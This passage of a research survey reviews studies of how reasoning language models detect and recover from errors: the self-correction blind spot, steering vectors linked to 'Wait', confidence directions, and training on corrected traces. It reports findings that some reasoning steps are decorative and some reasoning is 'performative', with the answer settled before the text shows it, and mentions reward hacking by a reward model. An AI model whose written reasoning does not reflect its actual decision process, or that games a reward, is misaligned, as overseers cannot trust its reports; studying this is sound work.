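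The choice of problems also widened the difference between the results. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model had solved. Yang and colleagues used a model of the same size and family to write their wrong solutions, and left out the questions it answered correctly in all five attempts. Their test of wrong solutions therefore excluded many easy questions of the kind that made up the other study.

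The position of the inserted text also matters. Yang and colleagues put their text before anything the model had written, whereas the other study kept at least about a tenth of the original trace. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) tested the effect of position directly with 15 open reasoning models. It interrupted each model's trace with the opening of that model's own reasoning about a different question. On mathematics problems that every model had solved in all eight attempts, the models still reached the right answer 74.9% of the time on average.

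Interruptions at the start of the reasoning reduced recovery the most, far more than interruptions a fifth of the way in. Models usually restate the question in their first paragraph, so Li and Goyal repeated the test with that paragraph left in place, and average recovery exceeded 83.5% for all but two models. The model can return to the restated question in its own trace, even though the restatement adds no information.

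Performance on ordinary benchmarks did not predict recovery. AM-Thinking-32B had the best average math score but recovered only 33.4% of the time, compared with 98.4% for the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. Training may explain part of this difference. Small models distilled from AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than those distilled from two other teachers, even though every training trace was correct. Reinforcement learning with GRPO then closed the gap.

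Recovery is less common when errors arise naturally. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from 40.8% of detected failures on MATH-500, compared with 17.8% for ordinary instruction-following models. On LogiQA2, a logic benchmark, the instruction-following models recovered more often. Inserted errors are often easier to fix because researchers place them in problems the model is known to solve, while natural errors tend to occur at the limits of its abilities.

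### The same error from a user and from the model

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether ordinary models are unable to correct their own errors or simply don't. It places the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response. In one simple example, the user asks for 1 + 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other version, the user only asks the question, and the model's response begins with the answer 3. The model corrects the user's error but leaves its own unchanged and ends its turn.

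Tsui calls the difference the *self-correction blind spot*:

$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's response}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when an error is presented as its own instead of the user's. For example, a model that is right in 55.6% of cases with the user's errors and 36.3% with its own has a blind spot of 1 − 36.3/55.6, or 34.7%. The mean across 14 open non-reasoning models was 64.5%, which doesn't mean that they miss 64.5% of their mistakes.

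Appending "Wait" to the wrong response cut the blind spot by 89.3%, to roughly 7%, without any training. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% of its reasoning counterpart, R1-0528. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B rose from 11.7% to 86.8%, slightly above its 84.3% with reasoning on. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot even without the added "Wait", which fits the high recovery rates that von Recum and colleagues found.

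The two conditions differ in whether the model has to keep writing, as well as in who made the error. The model can end its turn after its own wrong answer, but it has to write a new response when the wrong answer comes from a user. "Wait" also keeps the model writing. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the conversation.

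Tsui also collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. This is a lower bound on the share they had the knowledge to catch, but it shows that the 64.5% figure is a poor measure of how often models overlook correctable errors in normal use.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, give more weight to how a conversation labels its parts. They put a wrong claim in a model's reasoning, then repeated it as a user message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory. In every condition they also asked the model to audit its reasoning. Repeating the claim under one of these labels increased explicit rejections by 23 to 93 points, and the increase was significant in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. In a control test, repeating the claim inside the reasoning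 barely helped.

Final accuracy hardly changed, because the models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. Each combination had only 30 problems. Chen and colleagues argue that the label matters more than the word "Wait", but they put "Wait" in a user message, so their experiment doesn't test its effect in the model's own response, where Tsui put it.

### Correction words in training data

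Tsui attributes the blind spot to a lack of corrections in fine-tuning data. To support this, Tsui first counted words and phrases such as "Wait", "But", "Hold on" and "Hmm" in eight datasets. In five ordinary datasets, the median example contained none, and at least 95% of examples contained at most one. In two large collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170.

These counts are per example, so much of the difference could come from reasoning traces being longer. "But" also often appears in text that doesn't correct anything. One exception to the pattern is s1K-1.1, a small dataset used to train reasoning models, which has a median of zero.

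A fine-tuning experiment is better evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning traces, and its blind spot shrank by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, while the tests were mostly mathematical, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of correction rather than the knowledge it needed for the test questions.

Even with a smaller blind spot, the fine-tuned model often failed to correct errors. On problems with real mistakes from model-written solutions, it reached the right answer in only 23.2% of cases when the mistake was presented as its own and 29.5% when it was presented as a user's. The experiment shows that training on traces with corrections can reduce the blind spot in one model, but it doesn't show that a lack of such traces caused the blind spot in all 14 models. Tsui also found that adding "Wait" and changing the model's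 internal representation of who is speaking increased correction in largely separate ways, so the blind spot may have more than one cause.

### The spectral explanation

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical cause. On their account, an error disturbs the model's internal state, and this disturbance fades or grows as the model writes. They multiply the effects of successive steps, from the first to step T:

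$$F_T=J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_2\,J_1$$

Each J_t is a matrix of derivatives describing how a small change in the state before step t alters the state after it. The *spectral radius* of F_T, written ρ, is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If ρ is below 1, applying F_T again and again eventually shrinks any disturbance to nothing. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1. They also claim that a marker such as "Wait" works exactly when

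$$\kappa>\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

where κ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the marker changes the state.

The two claims conflict. For Llama-3-8B, the estimated ρ is 1.31, which gives a threshold of about −0.13, so every possible marker exceeds it, even one with no effect. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is vacuous when ρ ≥ 1 and say that such models first need reinforcement learning, yet Tsui's "Wait" worked without training. To account for the 89.3% reduction, they set ρ to 0.95 and κ to 0.243, well above the resulting threshold of 0.026. But a model with ρ = 0.95 should have no blind spot to reduce, and exceeding the threshold doesn't predict the size of the reduction.

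The proofs have problems too. The algebra for the marker gives a κ *below* the threshold, but the text then states the opposite. The proof about the blind spot relies on the effect of applying F_T repeatedly, although a disturbance passes through it only once. A single pass can enlarge a disturbance that repeated passes would eventually shrink. For example, a matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) has a spectral radius of 0.5, but it turns the vector (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), which is about ten times as long. Even if a disturbance fades, the model may have lost track of the error without correcting it.

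The theory also depends on a difference between errors a model generates and errors that come from outside. But in both conditions of Self-Correction Bench, the researcher inserts the error.

Petrova and Vejsiu report an average blind spot of 64.5% across their four language models before any intervention, but their figures for the individual models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average about 36%. Their estimates of ρ are above 1 for the two models with large blind spots and below 1 for the two reasoning models. This matches the difference Tsui had already found between ordinary and reasoning models, but it doesn't show that ρ causes that difference. Petrova and Vejsiu attribute the lower values to reinforcement learning, but one of their two reasoning models is a distilled version of R1, which learned from written traces through SFT.

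## What happens inside the model before it backtracks

Petrova and Vejsiu's theory is about a model's internal state, which other researchers have recorded and altered while the model was writing. They found signals that appear before the word "Wait". Strengthening these signals makes a model backtrack more, and weakening them makes it backtrack less. Suppressing backtracking this way also tests whether it helps, since the question and the model's weights stay the same.

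### Activations and steering vectors

For every token, each layer of a language model computes a list of numbers called *activations*. Most of the studies below use the *residual stream*, a running total that each layer reads and adds to. In Llama-3.1-8B, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token and passes through 32 layers. After the last layer, the model converts these numbers into probabilities for the next token.

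A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the points recorded before backtracks lie, on average, to one side of the others, the line between the two averages gives a direction. Researchers calculate it as a *difference of means*, shown here in slightly simplified form:

$$v=\frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{i\in D_+}a_i-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}a_i$$

Here a_i is the residual stream at position i after one chosen layer. D is the set of all sampled positions, and D₊ contains only those just before a backtrack. If each activation had two numbers instead of 4,096, the average over D₊ might be (3, 1) and the average over D (1, 1), which gives v = (2, 0). Including the D₊ positions in the second average makes v a little shorter but doesn't change its direction.

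To *steer* the model, researchers add a multiple of v to the activations as the model writes:

$$a'=a+\alpha v$$

A positive α pushes the model towards the state it is usually in before a backtrack, and a negative α pushes it away. Used this way, v is called a *steering vector*. Any two groups of activations have somewhat different averages, so researchers can always compute a vector. To find out whether v affects backtracking, they have to add it and see how the model's behavior changes.

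### A direction that the base model already has

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, with the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it by distilling R1. They proceeded as follows:

1. The distilled model answered 300 prompts in ten categories, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where it backtracked.
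2. Both models read these same traces, and the researchers recorded the activations at layer 10.
3. For each model, they computed a steering vector from the tokens 8 to 13 places before a backtracking sentence. These usually fall at the start of the previous sentence.
4. They added each vector to each model while it was writing and measured what share of the words were "wait" or "hmm".

Both vectors made the distilled model backtrack, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the distilled model's own. Neither made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that precedes backtracking, and that fine-tuning teaches the model to backtrack in response to it.

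The two vectors had a *cosine similarity* of about 0.74. This measure is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Two random vectors in a space this large would almost always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero. Some similarity was likely anyway, because one model started from the other's weights and both processed the same text. The stronger evidence is that the base model's vector works in the distilled model.

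Almost any addition to the residual stream disturbs a model, so the researchers tried five other changes for comparison. They added the average activation, added random noise, and scaled up the existing activations. They also added vectors computed from sentences that make deductions or set up the problem. The model wrote "Wait" far more often with the backtracking vector than with any of these. Random noise also made "Wait" slightly more frequent than usual while the text stayed coherent, and the researchers did not establish why.

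The base model's layer-10 vector seems to act through later layers, which respond to whatever it represents, rather than by directly raising the probability of "Wait". The researchers tested this with the *logit lens*, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. The layer-10 vector did not noticeably raise the scores of tokens containing "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did raise them but were worse at steering.

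It is unclear what the direction represents. Ward and colleagues tried interpreting it as "uncertainty", but the results were inconclusive. In ordinary traces the direction is active much of the time, often with no backtrack nearby, and some backtracks happen when it is inactive. Steering with it also has to be moderately strong to have an effect. The researchers suspect that it is one of several signals that jointly trigger backtracking.

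All these results come from a single pair of models. Counting "wait" and "hmm" would also miss any backtracking that the steered base model expressed in different words. Since the distilled model learned from written traces, the experiment can't show what reinforcement learning adds.

### Features that raise and lower "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues looked for many such signals at once in the same two models (*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, 2025). They trained a *crosscoder*, a network that breaks the activations of both models into a common set of features, only a few of which are active at any one time. For each of its 32,768 features, they estimated how much switching it off would change the probability of "wait". They then studied the 50 features that raised this probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

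Features that seemed to exist only in the distilled model were more common among those that lowered the probability of "wait". The researchers warn that the method for sorting features by model is imprecise, but the result suggests that fine-tuning also teaches a model when to carry on without a "wait".

The researchers then steered individual features while the model looked for three primes that add up to 100. Depending on the feature, the model went back to its first approach, recalled unrelated facts, or got stuck repeating "I don't know". Strengthening one feature made the model declare its answer final, while weakening the same feature made it try again.

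They also steered four features, one at a time, on 100 problems from MATH-500. Answers typically became 21–45% longer. Accuracy stayed within 3 points of the original 81% for the three features that lower the probability of "wait". Steering with the one feature that raises it also made answers longer, and accuracy fell to 61%. One feature is too few to generalise from, but this result shows that steering a model towards the outward signs of backtracking does not necessarily lead it to correct its errors.

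### Confidence and the decision to stop

A model could plausibly stop each time it states an answer, and its confidence might determine whether it does. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues tested this in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They used three 32-billion-parameter models, from the Olmo 3, Qwen3 and R1-distilled Qwen families, on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge.

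Depending on the model, 84–89% of rollouts repeated a single answer, about five to nine times each on average. The next word was one like "Wait", "But" or "Hmm" after more than half of the proposals in the middle of a trace, compared with about 2% or less of final proposals.

To measure confidence, the researchers interrupted the model after a proposal and added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". The proposal's score was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each. They then computed a *confidence direction*, the difference between the mean activations of 100 high-scoring proposals and 100 low-scoring ones. For comparison, they computed a *commitment direction* from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones.

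Next, they steered with each direction at a single token and measured the confidence score and the probability that a backtracking word comes next. The table shows the difference in each measure between positive and negative steering.

| Model | Backtracking word, confidence direction | Backtracking word, commitment direction | Score, confidence direction | Score, commitment direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
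| Olmo 3 32B | 58.5 points | 55.6 points | 4.7 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.5 points | 64.1 points | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | 74.4 points | 81.4 points | 6.1 | 0.6 |

The confidence direction controls backtracking about as well as the commitment direction, which was computed for that purpose, but the commitment direction barely affects the confidence score. This is what one would expect if confidence is one of the causes of backtracking, since changing backtracking directly would not change the model's confidence.

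The logit lens supports this reading. In Olmo, the confidence direction runs from words such as "flawless" to words such as "questionable". The commitment direction runs from "However" and "But" to the marker that closes the reasoning, so it seems to act on word choice. The two directions are nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.028 around the layers where steering works best.

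Confidence tends to rise over a trace, so Cheng and colleagues checked whether the confidence direction only tracks position in the trace. When they rebuilt the direction from high- and low-confidence proposals at similar positions, it kept 89% of its effect on backtracking.

It is less certain that models use this direction without steering. In Olmo and Qwen3, proposals that lie further along it are more often final, with rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the distilled model the correlation is zero, even though steering works there too. Unlike the distilled model, Olmo and Qwen3 were trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the researchers suggest testing whether such training strengthens the link. Confidence also can't fully explain why models settle on an answer, because they sometimes do so while remarking that they have already spent too long on the problem.

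### Steering whole traces

The researchers also kept steering as the model continued from a proposal. After proposals in the middle of a trace, adding confidence shortened the rest of the response by 1,323 tokens on average and removed about four further proposals. Reducing confidence added 2,511 tokens and nearly five proposals. At the strengths the researchers selected, overall accuracy changed by no more than 1.2 points in any model, but doubling the strength of the negative steering lowered Qwen3's accuracy by 41 points.

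On one AIME 2026 problem, for example, Olmo had reached the correct answer, 107. Without steering, it immediately wrote that a smaller number might work, since this was an olympiad problem. When steered toward confidence, it wrote that it kept arriving at 107, then finished.

When the researchers steered gently from the first token, responses became 8–20% shorter and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. Olmo's score on AIME 2026 dropped from 80.8% to 75.8%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the drop could be chance. Starting after 5,000 tokens recovered most of the lost accuracy but shortened responses by only 3–10%. Early doubt may therefore be more useful than late doubt, which fits the results of "First Try Matters".

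### What unchanged accuracy can hide

*Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, reports that the decision to change course forms inside a model before it writes "Wait" or "Actually". Removing the internal signal behind this decision roughly halved backtracking without changing the models' accuracy. This held for several model families, in mathematics and in other kinds of reasoning. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning does not improve accuracy through backtracking.

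It also maps the mechanism in one model as a circuit with four parts: a sensor, an evaluator that tracks whether the reasoning so far is correct, a gate that combines the two, and an actuator that produces the word. The base model already has every part except the gate, which reinforcement learning adds. How the sensor and evaluator combine depends on the subject, and the paper's pre-registered framework correctly predicted this in every domain tested.

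The gate is spread over many directions in the residual stream, and steering along only a few of them does not recover it. This is compatible with the results above, because Ward and colleagues' single vector caused backtracking only in a model that had already learned to backtrack, where it could have acted as an input to something like the gate. Their reasoning model learned from written traces, so any gate it has can't have come from reinforcement learning on that model.

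Unchanged accuracy is limited evidence that backtracking is useless, because about half the backtracking remained, and that half could include most of the cases that affect the answer. The intervention may prevent backtracking only when the internal signal of a possible error is weak.

The expected loss is also small. Kang and colleagues found that everything models wrote after their first candidate answer added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. If halving backtracking halved that gain, the loss would be 0.7 to 1.75 points. For a model that gets 80% of 1,000 problems right, the standard error of the difference between two independent runs is

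$$\sqrt{\frac{2\times 0.8\times 0.2}{1000}}\approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 points. A real loss of this size could easily pass for no change. Comparing the two conditions problem by problem would help, but a test would still need many problems on which backtracking could alter the result.

Average accuracy can also stay level because gains and losses cancel. Cheng and colleagues looked for this in two groups of proposals: wrong answers to questions the model had also answered correctly at some point, and right answers to questions it had also got wrong. The table adds up their results for the three models.

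| What happened after the proposal | No steering | More confidence | Less confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 121 of 744 | 97 of 744 | 136 of 744 |
| Right answer became wrong | 58 of 652 | 45 of 652 | 73 of 652 |

Adding confidence removed a fifth of the rescues, but it also prevented a similar share of the cases where the model abandoned a right answer. The exact shares are unreliable because the continuations came from fewer than 200 proposals in each group. Still, they show how suppressing backtracking can change the outcomes of individual problems in both directions with little change in accuracy. Rescues also have little effect on an average over mostly easy questions.

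However, one result suggests that productive doubt may not often decide the answer. *VERS* (2026) steered a model away from doubt but used a probe to suspend the steering where a useful check might be about to start. Compared with suspending the steering at random about equally often, using the probe preserved twice as many episodes of productive doubt (0.48 per rollout versus 0.24). Yet accuracy was no better (86.75% versus 87.75%), and the probe saved fewer tokens (20.1% versus 29.5%) because it also let through long runs of redundant doubt. The accuracy result is weak evidence, though, since one extra episode per four rollouts could have affected only a limited number of answers.

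### Checks that the model ignores

A check protects against errors only if the model uses its result. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested this by making small random changes to the numbers in a trace and asking for the answer straight away. They call a step *decorative* if it has almost no effect on that answer. Their True-Thinking Score for a step s is

$$\mathrm{TTS}(s)=\tfrac12\Big(|p_{11}-p_{10}|+|p_{01}-p_{00}|\Big)$$

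where p is the probability of the model's original answer. The first subscript is 1 if the earlier steps are intact and 0 if the researchers have altered them. The second does the same for the step itself.

The first difference shows whether the answer depends on the step when everything before it is sound. A check of correct work usually scores low on this measure, because the earlier steps have already settled the answer. The second difference shows whether the step can still lead to the answer when the earlier work is wrong. Suppose the probability is 0.98 with everything intact and 0.97 with only the check altered. With the earlier steps altered, it is 0.60 if the check is intact and 0.10 if it isn't. The score is then (0.01 + 0.50)/2 = 0.255, almost entirely because the check would help correct an error.

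The researchers count a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most decorative steps were intermediate calculations. In a post about an earlier version of the work, Zhao, Sun and colleagues reported that around 12% of checks were decorative in a Qwen-2.5 model and 21% in a Nemotron model. So "aha moments" can be fake by this definition, but most checks in those two models had some effect.

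The method suits checks better than changes of approach. A sentence such as "Let me try another method" has no numbers to alter, and demanding an immediate answer underestimates its importance, so Bogdan and colleagues let the model continue. An immediate answer also leaves the model no chance to detect a contradiction between a check and the earlier steps. Models usually recovered from an inserted error in von Recum and colleagues' experiments, which let them keep writing.

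Zhao, Sun and colleagues also computed a steering vector from the difference between steps with high and low scores. They applied it to checks that were correct but that the model had ignored in favour of earlier, altered steps. Steering at the best layer recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases. On average, steering nearly tripled the attention from later tokens to the steered steps.

The comparison with random vectors is less convincing for the reverse test, in which steering should make a model ignore a misleading step. For Nemotron on AIME problems, the reversed vector corrected 91.2% of the wrong answers, but a random vector of the same length corrected 76.5%. The reported results are also the best from any layer, which makes every method look better than it would at a layer chosen beforehand.

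### When doubt reflects a change of mind

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked which answer DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b favoured during reasoning. They trained a probe to read the activations of all the tokens so far and predict which of four options the model would finally choose. Another language model read the same partial trace and judged whether the text had reached an answer yet.

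On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe could often identify the final answer near the start of the reasoning, long before the text showed it. The researchers call this *performative* reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, both the probe and the reader started near chance and improved together, particularly for R1, so the model seemed to be working out its answer as it wrote.

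A language model also marked where the reasoning backtracked, reconsidered or came to a sudden realisation. These moments occurred almost only in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot, and they were less common when the reasoning model was confident throughout. Boppana and colleagues take this as evidence that backtracking reflects real uncertainty and is not just a learned writing style.

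That conclusion holds better for whole responses than for each individual "Wait". The researchers got inconsistent results when they tested whether backtracks coincide with the shifts. The difficulty of the question could again explain both the backtracks and the shifts.

*Oops, Wait* (2026) divides the occurrences of "wait" in a single trace at the point where the probability of the answer jumps. It calls those before the jump *rethink* and those after it *recall*. The first kind typically explores or extends a line of reasoning, and the second typically introduces a double check. A model can therefore be unsure early in a trace and still fill the end of it with checks of an answer it has already settled on. This would explain how backtracking can accompany real shifts in Boppana and colleagues' data while most rollouts in Cheng and colleagues' study propose only one answer.

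### Revising an answer without writing

Some models do their extra reasoning without producing text. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly before answering. Huginn was trained with varying numbers of passes, so the researchers could stop it after any pass and see which answer it would give.

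The study used 260 multiple-choice questions with 30 passes each, and repeated every question with the options in 25 different orders. A revision counted if one option led for at least three passes in a row, and another later led for at least three and became the final answer. For instance, when asked how to classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm".

Such revisions occurred in 32% of cases, and accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. Cui and Ye conclude that the model is more accurate because it revises, but they did not test whether accuracy falls when it is prevented from revising. The difference in accuracy may instead be due to differences between the questions in the two groups.

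Which answers the model abandoned is better evidence that its revisions are not random. In 72% of revisions, it abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, for four options. But their breakdown of abandoned answers lists only the three wrong options, so 33% is a fairer comparison, and 72% is still far above it. The model switched to the right answer in 52% of revisions and to another wrong answer in the rest.

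The model's predictions also kept changing for 54% more passes when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. It did not have to write "Wait" or anything else to do any of this. According to Cui and Ye, neither the architecture nor the training objective prescribes this kind of search. However, the questions were short, and the model only had to move probability from one listed option to another. A model that backtracks in a long written solution also has to find the faulty step and work out a replacement.

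## Teaching backtracking with written examples

The base model in Ward and colleagues' experiment had an internal direction that precedes backtracking, but strengthening that direction did not make the model backtrack. A model also has to learn what to write after an error. The most direct way to teach this is supervised fine-tuning on examples that contain errors and their corrections.

### Why clean solutions teach little about recovery

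A model fine-tuned on clean solutions never practises continuing from a mistake, because the earlier tokens in those solutions are always right. When it answers a question, it continues from its own text, which may well contain a mistake. If a model gets each step right 98% of the time, it will complete 20 steps without an error in about 67% of attempts (0.98²⁰). If it could repair half of its errors as they occurred, it would finish with no unrepaired errors in about 82% of attempts (0.99²⁰).

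Ordinary text contains few such repairs because writers delete their errors, as Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Physics of Language Models*. Adding errors to the training data might teach the model to make them. Developers can exclude the errors from the loss, the quantity that training reduces, but this seems to leave only the correct steps, which clean solutions already contain.

The difference is in what comes before those steps. A clean solution trains the model to write step C after step A, while a corrected one trains it to write C after A, a wrong step B and a remark that B is wrong. Even if C is worded the same in both, the corrected solution teaches the model to write it after a mistake, which clean solutions never do.

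### Which tokens count

Here is how a developer might turn the Countdown puzzle from the first section into a training example. The numbers are 2, 7, 9 and 25, and the target is 75.

| Part of the example | Counts in the loss | What the model practises |
|---|---|---|
| 25 × 2 = 50. | no | nothing, but the later parts follow from it |
| Wait, 50 can't reach 75 with 7 and 9. | yes | recognising the dead end |
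| I'll go back and add the 9 first. 25 + 9 = 34. | yes | replacing the wrong step |
| 34 × 2 = 68, and 68 + 7 = 75. | yes | finishing from the new step |

Leaving tokens out in this way is called *loss masking*. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t} m_t\,\log P_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Here x is the question, y_t is the token at position t, and y_{<t} is everything before it. The mask m_t is 0 for tokens in the error and 1 for the rest. The error stays in the model's context, but training does not make the error more likely.

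The examples in that paper consist of an answer, a critique and, if the answer was wrong, a revision. If the critique confirms the answer, the example ends there, so the model also learns when to stop. *SWE-Lego* (2026) applies masking to software agents, using error messages from the terminal to find the faulty steps. This improved performance by more than 2 percentage points.

Masking is not always necessary. Ye and colleagues pretrained models on arithmetic word problems generated by a program. Some solutions included steps that began to define a quantity that could not yet be computed, followed by a marker for going back. When about half the steps had such an error, accuracy on the hardest problems in one dataset rose from 78% to 94%, with the same number of training tokens. Average accuracy across all the tests was 97.5% without masking and 97.7% with it.

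The unmasked models did not copy the errors much because a correct step was usually still the most likely one. At an error rate of 20%, the model backtracked fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. At 50%, it backtracked two to four times, and masking reduced this. So masking did more to prevent needless errors than to raise accuracy.

### Recognising an error and fixing it

Ye and colleagues also tried adding the corrections later, to models pretrained on clean solutions. They first used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small update and leaves the original weights unchanged, but accuracy did not improve significantly. Training all the weights did improve accuracy, but it took as much training as including the corrections from the start.

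Detecting errors was much easier than correcting them. A very small update let a model trained only on error-free solutions detect its errors with 99% accuracy. But using this detector to discard bad steps and sample new ones raised accuracy on one hard test only from 78% to 80%, while a model pretrained on corrections reached 95%.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fine-tuned the model with LoRA, using training data that contained between 10% and 90% masked self-correction examples. With more of these examples, the model made a second attempt more often, but its attempts succeeded no more often. They note that steering the model's activations during the test could have limited the quality of any correction.

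In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025), a Qwen2.5 model trained on multiplication examples with inserted errors sometimes recognised its mistake and then made the same one again. Giving the correction tokens up to twice the normal weight in the loss hardly changed how often it recognised or corrected errors.

Inserted errors may differ too much from the ones a model makes itself. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, avoid this problem by using the model's own failures:

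1. The model attempts each of 3,000 hard mathematics problems eight times.
2. The researchers take the attempts that ended in a wrong answer and cut them off halfway.
3. The model writes five new continuations from each cut.
4. The researchers keep the continuations that reach the right answer and train on those, with the failed first half masked.

They compared training on recoveries with training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions, also written by the model. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 30.0% before training, 34.7% after training on correct solutions and 37.5% after training on recoveries. For the 14-billion-parameter version, accuracy was 40.0%, 43.3% and 45.3%, respectively. In another comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on recoveries wrote "reconsider" 66 times on AIME 2024, compared with 29.

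These gains may not all come from practice in recovery. The first half of a failed attempt doesn't necessarily contain an error. The recoveries also come only from problems that the model sometimes gets wrong, which are probably harder than the problems behind the correct solutions. AIME 2025 has just 30 problems, and accuracy on it differed by 10 points between two versions of the recovery data, so a gain of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence.

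### Self-backtracking

The methods described so far leave the error in the text and teach the model to write a correction after it. In *Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the model only flags the error. A search program then deletes the faulty step and has the model try again. The researchers call this *self-backtracking*.

The model trains on equal numbers of two kinds of example. For a Countdown puzzle with the numbers 2, 39, 45 and 10 and the target 62, the clean example is 45 − 39 = 6, 10 × 6 = 60, 2 + 60 = 62. The backtracking example is 45 − 39 = 6, 39 + 6 = 45, followed by a *backtrack token*. Its second step breaks the rules because it uses 39 again. The example ends at the token, without showing the correction.

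The loss has three parts, each averaged over the relevant examples:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log p(y\mid x)\;-\;\log p(\text{prefix}\mid x)\;-\;\log p(\text{back}\mid x,\ \text{prefix},\ a_{\text{err}})$$

The first part trains the model to write the whole clean solution, y. The second trains it to write the correct steps that open a backtracking example (here, 45 − 39 = 6). The third trains it to write the backtrack token after the wrong step, a_err (here, 39 + 6 = 45). No part rewards the model for writing a_err.

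When the trained model answers a question, the search works as follows:

1. The model samples N continuations.
2. Those without a backtrack token become candidate answers.
3. The program picks about √N of those with the token, returns each to the state before the flagged step, and samples again. It repeats this up to b times.
4. It returns the candidate with the lowest *perplexity*, meaning the one whose tokens the model finds most probable on average.

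N therefore sets how widely the program searches, and b sets how many times it can go back. With b = 0, the program never goes back, and it uses the token only to discard bad continuations.

The table shows the accuracy Yang and colleagues reported on 5,000 Countdown puzzles with new combinations of numbers. "Greedy" means the model writes one answer, always choosing the most probable token.

| Training data and method of answering | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.2-3B |
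|---|---|---|
| Clean solutions, greedy | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| Clean and backtracking examples, greedy | 28.9% | 31.1% |
| Clean and backtracking examples, search with N = 32, b = 0 | 70.7% | 67.0% |
| Clean and backtracking examples, search with N = 32, b = 1 | 73.5% | 68.8% |

The smaller model's improvement of more than 40 points comes almost entirely from sampling many continuations and discarding the flagged ones. Training on the backtracking examples did not improve accuracy with greedy decoding, and going back added only 2 or 3 points. The token is still a good filter. A separately trained reward model reached only 25.6% accuracy when choosing among 32 answers from the smaller model, which the researchers attribute to reward hacking.

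Most of the flagged errors were easy to recognise. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and colleagues (2025) list three kinds: valid steps that lead away from the solution, incorrect arithmetic, and the use of numbers that aren't available. They mixed these in the ratio 1:2:2, so four fifths of the errors could be recognised without looking ahead. The "Wait" in the Countdown trace above requires looking ahead, because 25 × 2 = 50 is a correct and legal step.

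On the second task, finding the shortest path through a maze, the backtracking examples helped even without search. On 30 × 30 grids, greedy accuracy rose from 50.8% with clean paths alone to 83.0% with both kinds of example. Search with N = 8 raised accuracy to about 92%, whether or not the program could go back. A model trained to write out a complete search reached 88.1%, but it needed nearly 8,000 tokens per maze, compared with 239 for the greedy answers.

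The researchers then used the search to generate solutions, fine-tuned the model on the correct ones and repeated this three times. On Countdown, the resulting model reached 79.6% accuracy with greedy decoding, using 34 tokens on average. The search itself, with N = 16 and b = 1, reached 72.8% using the equivalent of 355 tokens. The final model answers directly because it learned from clean solutions that backtracking helped to find.

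### One long search or many short attempts

A model can also write out the whole search, dead ends included, in a single chain of thought. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is a better use of computation than making several independent attempts. They trained small models from scratch, with 17 million parameters for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku.

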